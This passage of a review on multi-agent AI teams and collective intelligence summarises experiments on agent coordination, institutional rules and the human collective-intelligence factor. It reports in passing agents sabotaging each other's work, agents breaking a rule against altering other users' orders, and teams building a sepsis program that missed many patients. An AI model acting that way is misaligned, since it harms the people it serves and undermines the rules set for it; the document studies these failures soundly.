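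When the researchers assigned the jobs in advance, extra agents sped up parallel projects the most and serial projects hardly at all, as the law predicts. Even on parallel projects, GPT-5.2 and Gemini teams were slower than predicted, while Claude teams were not significantly slower.

However, the law is a questionable upper limit for these projects, because it assumes that nobody does parallel work during the sequential part. In the mixed project, one agent could work through the chain while another did the ten independent jobs. If all the jobs took equally long, two agents would finish twice as fast as one, but the law's formula gives a maximum of only 1.33 times as fast. A team that matches the predicted speed may therefore still have wasted time.

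The agents did much worse when they had to divide the jobs themselves. The median speed-up was 1.36 with assigned jobs and 0.88 without, so a typical self-organised team was slower than one agent. Agents edited the same file at once, overwrote each other's finished work and started jobs before the ones they depended on. Self-organised teams failed a median of 19 tests along the way, compared with 4 for teams with assigned jobs. Their one advantage was that agents could take over a slow teammate's remaining jobs. The average wait for the slowest agent was 1.42 seconds per round, compared with 2.64 with assigned jobs.

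Teams also used more tokens to work faster. On serial projects with assigned jobs, they used 5.8 times as many tokens as one agent for an average speed-up of 1.13 times. Agents used some of those tokens to encourage each other.

### What the same money buys

Newer models come with built-in support for teams, in which a lead agent hands parts of a task to subagents. Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) compares single agents and teams on building 50 web applications from written specifications. It scores each application by the share of its tests that pass. Models can reason at medium or maximum effort, which also affects the cost.

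| Model and effort | Set-up | Score | Cost per app | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, medium | Single | 77.6% | \$1.22 | 12 min |
| GPT-6 Sol, medium | Team | 84.9% | \$3.07 | 12 min |
| GPT-6 Sol, maximum | Single | 89.0% | \$4.82 | 38 min |
| GPT-6 Sol, maximum | Team | 90.4% | \$8.54 | 28 min |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | Single | 91.5% | \$4.08 | 20 min |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | Team | 91.2% | \$9.10 | 27 min |
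| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | Single | 89.8% | \$23.77 | 75 min |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | Team | 93.2% | \$122 | 174 min |

Teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much as single agents with the same model and effort. Of the four differences in score, only the 7.3-point gain for GPT-6 Sol at medium effort is statistically significant. Much of the extra cost arises because every subagent has to keep rereading the specification and its own notes.

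Even the significant gain may have little to do with teamwork. The Sol team cost \$3.07, between the prices of Sol's two single agents. A straight line between those agents' results suggests that a single agent would score about 83.5% at that price, and a curve with diminishing returns to spending suggests about 85.3%. The team scored 84.9%, between the two estimates, so longer reasoning by one agent might have produced the same improvement. Vals AI did not test a single agent at exactly that price, and it ran each set-up only once.

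The two lead agents also organised the work differently. Sol's lead divided an application among parallel subagents within minutes and saved time, especially at maximum effort. Opus's lead usually wrote out how the parts should fit together, then used builders and testers in successive waves. This is closer to the sequential part of the work in Amdahl's formula, and Opus's teams took longer than its single agents.

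### Forty-five agents looking for security flaws

Searching software for security flaws is closer to brainstorming, because each new flaw adds to the total and one agent's mistake doesn't spoil another's work. Anthropic gave 45 agents running Claude Mythos Preview a shared forum and asked them to search 15 open-source projects and review each other's findings. A separate agent decided which findings were new and valid. For comparison, other agents running the same model worked independently, each searching an assigned part of the code.

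| | Flaws found | Tokens used | Flaws per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents with a forum | 266 | 27 million | 9.9 |
| Independent agents | 21 | 6.5 million | 3.2 |

Counting only flaws in the core directories, where the independent agents had to look, the forum group found about 4.9 per million tokens, and Anthropic calls the two methods comparable. The forum group seems about three times as efficient when all its finds are counted, but roughly half of them were outside the core directories.

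Anthropic also describes the methods as largely complementary, since only 12 flaws turned up in both searches. But those 12 are more than half of the 21 flaws the independent search found, so it would have added only nine to the forum group's 266.

The agents with a forum built tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw, which may well have helped. But unlike the independent agents, they were also free to search wherever flaws seemed easiest to find. A proper nominal group would be 45 agents with the same freedom and the same number of tokens but no forum. We could then measure the forum's contribution by combining these agents' lists, removing duplicates, and comparing the result with what the forum agents found. Since copies of a model tend to have the same ideas, agents without a forum might find many of the same flaws, in which case a forum would help mainly by preventing duplicated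 work.

### An online society that rarely replies

People on internet forums help each other without anyone organising them. *Superminds Test* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) looked for spontaneous collective intelligence, strictly defined as a group result better than the best member achieves alone, on Moltbook, a social network with over two million AI agents. The researchers' own agents posed as ordinary members and posted three kinds of task: hard exam questions, easy sums with the facts needed scattered over several comments, and games in which each agent only had to write the next number.

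| Task | Posts | Posts with no reply from other agents | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard exam questions | 2,158 | 98.4% | 0.14% solved by the discussion as a whole |
| Sums with scattered facts | 103 | 90.3% | 11 of 12 attempts correct |
| Counting | 50 | 70% | 6 of 17 replies correct |

Single models answering the same exam questions alone scored 7.0% (GPT-5.2) and 15.7% (Claude Sonnet 4.6), so the network did far worse than one agent. But this gap is almost no evidence of how well the agents reason together, because they rarely discussed the questions. On the 35 questions that got comments, the discussion as a whole was right three times, at least one comment was right four times, and the single models were right five and seven times. These differences are too small to support a conclusion.

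The sums are more informative. Agents that attempted one nearly always found the scattered facts and combined them correctly. In Steiner's terms, the group's loss was more one of motivation than of ability. Most members had no reason to answer a stranger's sum, and nobody had given them a common goal or the job of replying. Li and colleagues conclude that numbers alone don't produce collective intelligence. We can't infer from their results how two million agents would do if somebody organised them.

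### When the work can't be merged

For tasks that one agent can handle when given all the information, the results above mostly support the objection that teams are pointless if one capable agent does as well for less money. Teams added nothing on shared science questions, and for web applications a better model was a better buy than a team. One Opus 5.5 agent at medium effort scored higher than a maximum-effort team of Sol agents for less than half the price. The case for a single agent will probably get stronger as models improve.

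But the objection assumes that somebody can hand the whole job to one agent, and often nobody can.

- **Information.** A collection of documents may be too large for one agent to read, as in DocSweep. Larger memories will help with that, but not with secrecy. Two companies negotiating a merger won't give one agent both sides' confidential plans, and a hospital may have no right to send its patients' records to another hospital's agent.
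- **Permissions.** A bank may require that whoever requests a large payment can't also approve it. An agent with both powers would be cheaper and would defeat the purpose of the rule, which is that one error or one hacked account should not be enough to move the money.
- **Users.** People with different aims may each have their own agent. Anthropic told three agents to rewrite the same program, each in a different language, without telling them about one another. No single agent could have satisfied all three instructions. Many of the agents sabotaged each other's work, though 98% of the runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce.

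In such cases, an agent with all the information and every permission gives a useful upper limit on performance, but nobody can use one. The hospitals can only compare agents that exchange what the law allows with agents that exchange nothing, so a group of hospital agents could fall well short of the limit and still be worth its cost. The ladder from He et al. makes the same kind of comparison when information is split, because each of its independent agents has only the information that one member of the group would have.

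## Changing the rules or using a stronger model

The hospitals' agents can't merge into one, but somebody can still decide which records they exchange, who checks them and who acts on them. On one view, these rules matter more than the agents' ability, because a group does well when its rules get the right facts to whoever decides. More capable agents would help little if the rules kept those facts apart.

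Han calls a set of such rules an institution and distinguishes four kinds. The panel choosing between Ruth and Sam could adopt one rule of each kind.

| Kind of rule | What it settles | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Who sees and reports what | Every interviewer sends the chair all their notes |
| Admission | Which reports count as evidence | A claim counts only if a referee confirms it |
| Updating | How the shared record changes | New information replaces outdated entries |
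| Action | How the record reaches whoever decides | The panel votes with the full list in front of it |

Simply letting the panel vote again would not be an institution in this sense, because the information and the rules would stay the same.

### Telling a good rule from extra effort

To compare rules with intelligence, Han calculates a crossover:

$$\text{crossover} = \text{weak model's score with the rule} - \text{strong model's score without it}.$$

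Both scores are averages over the same tasks. If a weak model scores 90% with a rule and a strong model scores 60% without it, the crossover is 30 points in favour of the rule.

The rule may still not work for the supposed reason. Rules bring extra steps, and a second look at a problem can help whatever the rule is. Han therefore breaks the rule on purpose and measures the gain again. Suppose a rule sends each question to the agent with the right credentials. In the broken version, the agents follow the same procedure, but the credentials no longer indicate who knows what. The control compares the two gains:

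$$\text{validity} = \text{gain from the working rule} - \text{gain from the broken rule}.$$

If the weak model scores 40% without any rule, the working rule adds 50 points. If the broken rule still adds 40 points, only 10 of those 50 points come from the credentials. Han counts a positive crossover as evidence for a rule only if the validity score is positive too.

### Sixteen clue cards

In one of Han's tasks, the answer is one of 12 letters. Each of 16 cards gives a clue, such as "the answer is neither K nor E", but no single card is enough to identify the letter. Several workers running the same model copy their cards into a shared table, which accepts an entry only if it matches the card the worker saw. A final agent then answers from the table. The results depend on how Han deals the cards.

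| Deal | Decisive clues in the table | Tables that settle the answer | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 workers, 2 cards each | 36% | 0% | 26% |
| 3 workers, 4 cards each | 76% | 94% | 96% |
| 4 workers, 4 cards each | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Across Han's 50 tasks, Llama 3.1 8B with valid routing beat the newer and larger Llama 3.3 70B by 58 percentage points (95% interval 44 to 72). The larger model worked from the same cards but without the rules. Each system made five model calls per task.

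The task nearly guarantees this result, because an agent cannot work out a clue that nobody passes on, however well it reasons. The result shows that routing can matter more than a ninefold difference in size, but not that it often does. Sixteen short cards fit easily into one prompt, so if nothing forbids it, the simplest remedy is to give them all to one agent.

Admission rules had equally large effects. When several reports repeated the same wrong cue, voting and debate couldn't help, because the reports were not independent. The small model with a rule for checking records beat the large one without it by 68 points. In a cleaner comparison, Han kept the transcript fixed and misstated a single clue. Checking entries against the original card gave accuracy 50 points higher than checking only their format.

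### Where Han's rules stopped helping

In a simulation with reporters who could gain by misreporting, penalties of any size had no effect when audits could not tell false reports from true ones. When audits could tell them apart, auditing 10% of reports raised the group's accuracy from 26.5% to 53.5%. Without audits, reporters with better private information reached only about 40%. The evidence that audits deter lying comes only from these simulated reporters. When Han gave real language models the same choice, they reported honestly in all 2,400 decisions.

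Stronger models also made some rules unnecessary. Han tested three newer models on tasks about keeping a record current, finding the right expert and handling unreliable reports. The working rules helped DeepSeek V3.2 much more than the broken ones did, and Gemini 2.5 Pro somewhat more. Claude Sonnet 4.6 performed the same with either set in all three tasks, because it could work out from the raw material what the rules would have provided.

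A good record can also be hard to use. On questions that require facts from several documents, searching a map of the links between them found 13.5 percentage points more of the relevant passages than a keyword search did. But when Han gave an agent the same passages in each format, its accuracy was 6.7 points higher with a plain ordered list than with the map.

Most of these tasks are artificial, and the samples are small, with only 10 matched trials for each of the three newer models. Han matched the number of model calls rather than tokens or cost, so the trials with the rules may have used more computation than those without them.

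### The same traders in five markets

Each of Han's tasks contains a fault that a particular rule repairs. In *Artificial Institutions*, Chupilkin (2026) instead varied the rules of an ordinary market. Four buyers value an item at 100, 90, 70 and 50, and four sellers have costs of 30, 45, 65 and 85. The best outcome is three trades with a total gain of $(100+90+70)-(30+45+65)=120$. The table shows the percentage of this gain that each model's traders achieved.

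| Market | GPT-5 mini | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed bids, matched centrally | 92 | 98 | 64 | 100 | 89 |
| Open bidding, one trader at a time | 80 | 89 | 81 | 35 | 72 |
| Sellers post prices | 68 | 75 | 55 | 68 | 67 |
| Buyers post prices | 68 | 86 | 51 | 60 | 66 |
| Random pairs bargain | 54 | 57 | 33 | 81 | 56 |

GPT-5 mini under the best rule did far better than GPT-5 under the worst, as the rules view predicts. But no model or rule is best in every case. Gemini was perfect with central matching but came last in open bidding, where Claude had its best result. Across the 20 results, the choice of rule accounts for about 32% of the variation and the model for 22%. The other 46% comes from how particular models and rules combine, plus some chance, since each figure averages only ten markets.

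A rule can also limit what perfect players achieve. If buyers and sellers meet in random pairs and every pair that can gain from a trade makes one, the average gain is 101 out of a possible 120, or 84%. Gemini's 81% was close to the maximum under this rule. The other three models lost much more through their own bargaining than through the rule.

Fei, Guo and Xiao (2026), in *When Agents Evolve, Institutions Follow*, also found that the best design depended on the model, using teams organised like seven historical governments. A design from Tang China, in which a reviewer can send plans back, was the best for MiniMax M2.5 (88% of tasks completed) and the worst for Gemini 2.5 Flash (27%).

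### One agent for everyone, or one each

The traders had rules for dealing with each other, but agents that work for different people often have to share a resource without such rules. Paliskara and colleagues studied this situation. They compared teams of agents, one per user, with a single coordinator agent that serves all the users. The job queue and the clinic described earlier are two of their four environments. In the merge queue, four users each want a bug fix in a software release, but there isn't time to test every fix. In the personal assistant environment, users share a food order or a holiday booking, and one of them has a special request. Together the environments have 77 scenarios, and the researchers tested up to five models in each.

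The table shows results for teams whose agents could exchange messages. The figures for the job and merge queues are shares of the best achievable value. The clinic figure is the share of urgent patients who got an appointment in time without anyone else losing theirs for good. The last row shows how often the group honoured the special request.

| Environment | Opus 5 coordinator | Opus 5 team | Sonnet 5 coordinator | Sonnet 5 team |
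|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job queue | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Merge queue | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |
| Personal assistant | 88% | 44% | 75% | 37% |

Losing the message channel ruined teams' performance in the job queue but not in the clinic. In the personal assistant environment, teams without the channel almost never honoured the special request.

The researchers plan to release every scenario except those for the merge queue as a benchmark called MAMUBench. Running its 74 scenarios once with an Opus 5 team takes about 3.4 billion tokens, which most researchers can't afford.

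### A budget that runs out

In one job-queue scenario, no job finishes unless someone intervenes. Four researchers have jobs that need 288 million tokens in total, but their shared budget is 100 million. All the jobs start automatically and together use about 320,000 tokens a minute. At that rate, the budget runs out after a little over five hours, when every job is about a third done.

An agent that sees all four requests can easily find a sensible plan. Nadia needs her results for a launch review on Monday and Viktor needs his for a paper, while Omar's jobs are routine and Rosa writes that Friday would be fine. All of Nadia's jobs and half of Viktor's would fit the budget. But each team agent at first sees only its own user's request, so it has to ask the others or guess from the job list.

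Larger teams were less likely to do so. Participation also fell in larger teams of GPT-5.6 Sol agents, as it had with Sonnet 5. The share of GPT-5.6 Sol agents that ever acted dropped from 82% in teams of four to 25% in teams of sixteen. Teams that acted late, or spent many tokens on jobs that never finished, also scored lower. The larger teams had different scenarios, so team size may not explain the whole decline.

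Paliskara and colleagues then added a lead, an extra agent with no jobs of its own. This raised scores by 13 to 57 percentage points at every team size. Teams of four and eight beat the coordinator when the lead had instructions to rank jobs strictly by value.

That comparison favours the teams. Every lead was also told to put tokens where they did the most good and not to aim for equal shares, while the coordinator's instructions ended with "Do your best for everyone". Errors at the model's provider removed 227 of the 500 Sonnet 5 runs with the value-ranking lead.

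### When a lead makes things worse

The merge queue separates the effect of having a lead from the effect of knowing which fixes matter most. In its hardest scenario, four fixes need a total of 130 minutes on the only test machine, but the release closes after 105 minutes, so the best plan drops the least important fix. The table shows the percentage of that plan's value that each arrangement achieved.

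| Arrangement | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | 79 | 79 |
| Team | 65 | 55 |
| Team with a lead but no guidance | 38 | 44 |
| Team with a written charter, no lead | 81 | 58 |
| Team that knows the priority order | 97 | 67 |
| Team that knows the order and must drop the last fix | 83 | 95 |
| Lead and team that know the order | 45 | 67 |
| Lead and team that know the order, and the lead drops the last fix | 95 | 96 |

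Adding a lead without guidance made results worse. For Opus 5, knowing the release manager's priorities was enough without a lead, and the extra rule about dropping a fix lowered the score. For Sonnet 5, the same rule accounted for most of the improvement. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because arrangements that included the priority order had only four or five runs per scenario. The coordinator also never saw the order. The mixed results still fit the warning in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) that institutional mechanisms involve trade-offs and that formal rules can lead groups to organise in unintended ways.

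### Agents that knew and did not act

Teams in the clinic had between 17 and 52 agents, each acting for one caller. In half of the scenarios, a single call contained all the facts that made a patient's case urgent, while in the rest those facts were split across several calls. One invented patient, a 77-year-old man on the blood thinner warfarin, needs a test on the day he starts an antibiotic. When the facts are split across calls, he rings only to move next week's test, and his daughter mentions the antibiotic to a different agent while asking about an inhaler.

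Scattering the facts was the main problem for GPT-5.6 Sol. Its teams trailed the coordinator by 4 percentage points when the facts came together and by 36 when they were scattered. For Opus 5, the gap was 12 points with the facts together and 14 with them scattered, so scattering can't explain most of it.

The records of the patients whom Opus 5's teams failed support the same conclusion. In 80% of the cases where the facts were scattered, some agent had all of them by the end of the morning. That may have been too late to help, but in 57% of these cases the agent handling the patient had all the facts when it last acted. Most of the missed patients got an appointment on a later day. Seeing them the same day would have meant moving someone's routine appointment.

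The agents may have hesitated to cancel appointments they didn't manage. In the warfarin scenario, the coordinator manages all six routine appointments that stand in the way, while the first caller's agent manages only one. Cancelling a colleague's booking requires an extra confirmation. The written procedure explicitly lets an agent do this without the colleague's permission.

Paliskara and colleagues then instructed every team agent to offer urgent patients only same-day visits, act on what it heard about a patient from another caller, and make the booking before ending the call. With these instructions, the success rate of Opus 5 teams rose from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the Opus 5 coordinator's 84.3%. Sonnet 5 teams improved from 65.3% to 91.8%, above their coordinator's 74.2%.

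### A rule in the prompt and a rule in the software

In the personal assistant environment, agents often placed orders before reading the messages they had been sent. In one scenario, four colleagues share a \$92 dinner budget, and Darius, who has coeliac disease, has asked for two cheap side dishes so that the others can eat properly. Across all the scenarios, the agent that placed the order had been sent the special request in at least 94% of completed runs, but the request had reached its context in only 47% to 67%. A message arrives only when an agent's current turn ends, and many agents placed the order before then.

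Telling the agents to consult each other helped only partly. Adding house rules to the prompt raised the share of honoured requests from 44% to 58% for Opus 5 and from 37% to 61% for Sonnet 5. One rule forbade changing another user's items without first hearing from that user's agent, but agents broke it in over 90% of the harmful changes they still made to other users' items.

A software check worked better. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed Claude runs with a block on checkout until the agent had read its messages.

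| Rerun of failed runs | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 46% | 30% |
| Only a lead may check out | 47% | 29% |
| No checkout with unread messages | 73% | 62% |

Almost half of the failed Opus 5 runs succeeded when rerun unchanged, so chance plays a large part in these results. The rerun figures also can't be compared with those for the house rules, which come from fresh runs. Comparing the rows with each other is more useful, and shows that a lead added nothing while the check added about 30 points.

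### Were the agents unable to coordinate?

Three instructions took the team from 70.5% to 95.3%, so a fixed inability to do the work can't explain its earlier failures. The agents could find the patient's record, move an appointment and call the person who lost the slot, but they didn't do so reliably until someone told them to.

The result is weaker evidence that teams can match a coordinator, because the coordinator did not receive the new instructions and might have improved as well. Still, a few sentences of instructions raised the Opus 5 team's score by about 25 points, while the original gap was only 14. A gap measured under one set of instructions can therefore be smaller than the effect of changing them.

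There is still a good case for treating coordination as a separate ability. The researchers had studied the failures before choosing what to change, and they tested the clinic instructions on the same scenarios. Working out what a group needs is itself part of coordinating, as when somebody notices that three workers need one machine and suggests a queue. By that standard, the agents lacked the initiative to set up a good arrangement, though not the skill to follow one. The remedies also differed between environments and models, so no single set of instructions replaces that initiative. Where agents belong to different people, there may be nobody with the authority to appoint a lead.

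The researchers kept only clinic scenarios in which a Sonnet 5 coordinator could reach 80%. Choosing tasks that suit the coordinator tends to exaggerate its advantage, at least for Sonnet 5.

### A job that belongs to nobody

In the job queue, each agent looked after its own user's jobs but not the budget. Similarly, human bystanders are less likely to step in when others could, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility.

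Diffusion can occur even when agents share a goal. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that teams can behave less ethically than one agent running the same model. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) studied five Claude models to find out why.

One of their tasks is to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program should catch at least 95% of cases and cost at most \$1,000 per patient on average, but it can't do both. Among 100 test patients, 28 have sepsis, so it must treat at least 27 people at \$4,000 each. Sending the other 73 home costs \$500 each, which brings the average to at least \$1,445.

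A single agent wrote the whole program, while in each team, a manager divided the work among eight programmers. The share of sepsis cases caught by teams running Claude Mythos Preview was 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and 5 points or less for the other two models.

A lower score on safety isn't automatically a failure of coordination, because a program that treats fewer patients also saves money. To find out what had happened, Srinivasan and colleagues had another model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the complete program on real data, seen that it missed patients, and tried to fix it. Teams did these things less often. Averaged over the five models, single agents scored 0.241 higher than teams on a scale from 0 to 1, but only 0.039 higher after adjusting for the three behaviours. The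 share of the gap that the behaviours account for is

$$\frac{0.241 - 0.039}{0.241} \approx 84\%.$$

This is good evidence, but not proof, that none of the programmers took responsibility. The researchers observed the behaviours instead of assigning them, and the model they used to read the transcripts already had each run's outcome.

Telling every programmer to take responsibility for the whole system did not reliably help, and neither did having them review each other's work. Naming one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change any file, raised the score by 0.264. Adding a written safety specification as well brought the gain to 0.318, and doing both was the most reliable remedy. The specification alone raised the score by 0.152 but hardly changed how often the programmers tested or fixed the program. It seems to have made them more cautious rather than better coordinated.

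In a second task, the agents built a news recommender that had to attract readers without spreading misinformation. The three behaviours accounted for only 16% of the gap between teams and single agents in this task, and that share was not statistically significant. The table shows how much of the variation in safety scores each factor explains in the two tasks.

| Factor | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
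| Which model the agents run | 5% | 24% |
| How the work is organised | 16% | 6% |
| Testing, noticing harm and fixing it | 15% | 2% |

The organisation explains three times as much of the variation in results as the model does in the sepsis task, but a quarter as much in the news task, although both tasks use the same models and arrangements. These shares also depend on what the researchers chose to compare. All five models come from one developer, and including a much weaker model would probably have made the choice of model look more important.

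## Collective intelligence and collaborative ability as measurable traits

In Srinivasan and colleagues' experiments, the choice of model mattered most for the news recommender, while how the work was organised mattered most for the sepsis program. If the causes of success change that much between tasks, a group that does one task well may do another badly, and no single score can describe the group's ability.

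In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman found that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on most others. Psychologists attribute this to general intelligence, a trait they infer from the scores because they can't observe it directly. Some researchers have looked for a similar trait in groups, and others for a trait that makes one person a better teammate than another.

### From scores to a hidden trait

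The usual method is factor analysis. Suppose each group has some hidden level of ability, $c$, and its score on task $j$ is

$$x_j = \lambda_j c + e_j,$$

where $\lambda_j$ (the loading) is how strongly the task depends on that ability and $e_j$ is everything else, such as luck or special knowledge. If we measure $c$ and the scores in standard deviations, and the leftover parts are unrelated, tasks $j$ and $k$ correlate at $\lambda_j \lambda_k$. Tasks with loadings of 0.7 and 0.4, for example, correlate at 0.28. Factor analysis works backwards, from the correlations to the loadings.

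Researchers then report how much of the total variation in scores the first factor accounts for. If all $n$ tasks correlate with each other at $r$, the simplest version of the method gives

$$\frac{1 + (n-1)r}{n}.$$

When five tasks correlate with each other at 0.28, the first principal component explains 42% of the variance in scores. It would explain 20% even if the tasks were completely unrelated, so a share of about 40% is less impressive than it sounds.

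### The evidence for collective intelligence

*Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (Woolley, Chabris and colleagues, 2010) applied this method to 699 people in 192 groups of two to five. In the first of its two studies, 40 groups of three worked together for up to five hours. The table shows the correlations between these groups' scores on five tasks.

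| | Brainstorming | Visual puzzles | Moral reasoning | Shopping plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Visual puzzles** | 0.30 | | | |
| **Moral reasoning** | 0.12 | 0.27 | | |
| **Shopping plan** | 0.21 | 0.38 | 0.18 | |
| **Typing** | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.43 |

All ten correlations were positive, with an average of 0.28. The first factor accounted for 43% of the variation and the second for 18%. In the second study, with 152 groups, the figures were 44% and 20%. When only variation shared by the tasks was counted, the first factor accounted for 31% in the first study and 35% in the second. In individual intelligence tests, the first factor typically accounts for 30% to 50%.

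Woolley and colleagues call the first factor collective intelligence. In their first study, it correlated at 0.52 with how well a group then played checkers against a computer.

Members' own intelligence seemed to matter little. Across both studies, collective intelligence correlated at 0.15 with members' average intelligence and at 0.19 with the most intelligent member's. Average intelligence therefore accounted for only about 2% of the variation in collective intelligence (0.15 squared). Social sensitivity had a somewhat stronger correlation, at 0.26. The researchers measured it with the Reading the Mind in the Eyes test, in which people identify emotions from photographs of eyes. Groups in which a few people did most of the talking scored lower, and groups with more women scored higher, largely because the women did better on the eyes test.

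In the second study, groups also worked on an architectural design problem. Intelligence predicted how well 63 people did this task alone (0.33), but average intelligence didn't significantly predict how well groups did it (0.18). With samples of this size, the difference between 0.33 and 0.18 could easily be chance, so it doesn't show that intelligence matters less in groups.

### Low effort, or just clever members?

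Crede and Howardson (2017), in *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, reanalysed six samples and found that the general factor explained little of the variation on many tasks. The original table of results supports this. Collective intelligence correlated at 0.86 with the visual puzzles but at only 0.38 with brainstorming, so it accounted for 74% of the variation in puzzle scores and 14% in brainstorming scores. Both figures are overestimates, because each task's score helps to determine the factor.

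They also suspected that some groups hadn't tried. A group that gives up scores badly on everything, which makes the tasks correlate. Suppose one group in ten gives up and scores two standard deviations below the rest on every task, and nothing else links the scores. The correlation between any two tasks is then

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.9 \times 2^2}{1 + 0.1 \times 0.9 \times 2^2} = \frac{0.36}{1.36} \approx 0.26,$$

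almost as high as in the first study. Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018), in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups*, replied that the data don't support this explanation. Whether low effort even counts as an error is debatable, since keeping everyone working may be part of what makes a group good.

Bates and Gupta raised a different objection in 2017. They argued that a group's intelligence mainly reflects the intelligence of its members. Scores in their studies also had a sizeable first factor, but individual IQ accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.9, compared with the 0.15 that Woolley and colleagues found. Social sensitivity, turn-taking and the proportion of women were not significantly related to group scores.

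The original team and its collaborators responded with a much larger dataset. *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021) pooled 22 studies of 5,279 people in 1,356 groups and again found a general factor, which accounted for an average of 44% of the variation. How a group worked together predicted its collective intelligence better than its members' skill or its composition did. Carnegie Mellon University's press release, *Collective intelligence can be predicted and quantified, new study finds* (2021), describes the group's process as about twice as important as individual skill. But that comparison may favour process, because measuring how a group worked during a session partly measures how well the session went.

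### Who can replicate it

The pooled analysis is large but not independent. *High-performing teams* (Rowe, Hattie and Munro, 2024) points out that it included only the team's own studies, about half of them published, and left out those that used other tests. An earlier review, *g versus c* (Rowe, Hattie and Hester, 2021), covered 19 samples, only seven of them from researchers unconnected with Woolley. The original team and its collaborators reproduced the factor in every attempt, while every independent attempt failed at least in part.

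Many of the studies behind this pattern were too small to show which side is right. In that review, collective intelligence correlated at 0.26 with performance on separate tasks. A study needs about 114 groups to detect a correlation of that size 80% of the time, but the average sample had about 72. The review also found a correlation of only 0.06 between members' average IQ and group performance, but that estimate came from five samples, and earlier meta-analyses put the correlation at 0.28.

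The choice of tasks explains part of the disagreement. Graf-Drasch and co-authors compared 21 studies and found a single factor on well-structured tasks, which have one correct solution, but several factors on open-ended tasks such as planning or resolving a conflict. Members' intelligence should also matter most on well-structured tasks. *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks* (Blanchard, Aidman and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 105 pairs of people took three such tests. The pairs' collective intelligence correlated at 0.65 with their members' average intelligence, partly because one of the three tests was a parallel form of the test the members took alone. Social sensitivity also helped, but less than intelligence did, and equal turn-taking made no difference.

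The factor may therefore show up most clearly on the tasks where it is hardest to distinguish from individual intelligence, which would weaken the claim that it is a separate trait.

Collective intelligence may not be a single trait either. Rowe and co-authors' 2024 paper found two factors among 29 groups of students, though 29 groups are too few to establish the number of factors reliably. *The Structure of Collective Intelligence* (Kommol, Riedl and Woolley, 2025) reanalyzed the 22 pooled studies and concluded that three narrower abilities (collective memory, attention and reasoning) underlie the general one. An independent laboratory could make progress by giving the original tasks to several hundred groups and adjusting for a good measure of each member's intelligence.

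### Moving people between teams

A group score measures the whole group, so an employer can't use it to decide whom to hire. In *Team Players*, Weidmann and Deming (2021) estimated what each person adds to a team beyond their own skill. They first tested people alone on three kinds of task: memorising words, pictures and stories; solving visual puzzles; and finding the highest value of an unknown function by trial and error. They then had the same people do similar tasks in groups of three.

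From the members' solo scores, they predicted how well each group should do:

$$G_{gk} = \alpha_k \sum_{i \in g} X_{ik} + \varepsilon_{gk}.$$

Here $G_{gk}$ is group $g$'s score on task $k$, $X_{ik}$ is member $i$'s solo score on that kind of task, and $\alpha_k$ is how much solo skill counts toward the group's score. The residual $\varepsilon_{gk}$ is positive if the group scores higher than predicted. A chess grandmaster who joins a chess team will raise its score, but that alone doesn't make her a team player in this sense, because the formula already accounts for her skill.

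Suppose Ann, Ben and Cal score 6 points higher than predicted as a group. One of them may be a very good teammate, or the three may just suit each other. We can't tell which from this one group. Now suppose Ann and Ben each join three more groups with new partners.

| | First group | Second | Third | Fourth | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | +6 | +4 | +5 | +5 | +5 |
| Ben | +6 | −4 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

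Ann's groups keep doing better than predicted, so the credit probably belongs to her. People have to be assigned to groups at random, because if they chose their own teams, a popular person might attract good partners and get the credit for them.

Weidmann and Deming assigned each person to up to four groups and analysed 255 people in 343 groups. A team player who was one standard deviation better raised the group's score by 0.13 standard deviations, about 65% of the effect of skill at the task itself. In 5,000 simulated reshuffles of people among groups, an effect this large appeared only 2.6% of the time. Better team players scored higher on the eyes test (a correlation of 0.16) but not on the IQ test (0.05). Blanchard and colleagues warn that the eyes test also measures vocabulary, and that many people score too close to the top to be distinguished.

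Four groups give only a rough estimate for any one person. Suppose that luck and everything else move a group's score by 0.6 standard deviations. Averaged over four groups, this noise is still $0.6/\sqrt{4} = 0.3$, more than twice the effect, and only about

$$\frac{0.13^2}{0.13^2 + 0.3^2} \approx 16\%$$

of the variation in people's estimated scores would be real. It would take more than 20 groups per person before half of it was.

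That much noise may explain why the method did poorly on a new task. Weidmann and Deming asked 85 of the groups to crack a code. Groups with better team players did slightly better, but not significantly ($p = 0.185$). Groups with at least one outstanding team player did significantly better ($p = 0.041$), but this was one of four ways the researchers scored the groups. Weidmann and Deming regard the results as validation, which seems too generous.

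It is also unclear how team players improve their groups' performance. Their groups tended to keep working until time ran out, and the effect appeared even when members worked on separate parts of a task. This suggests that team players may get others to try harder rather than help them coordinate.

### Better than the person, or better than both?

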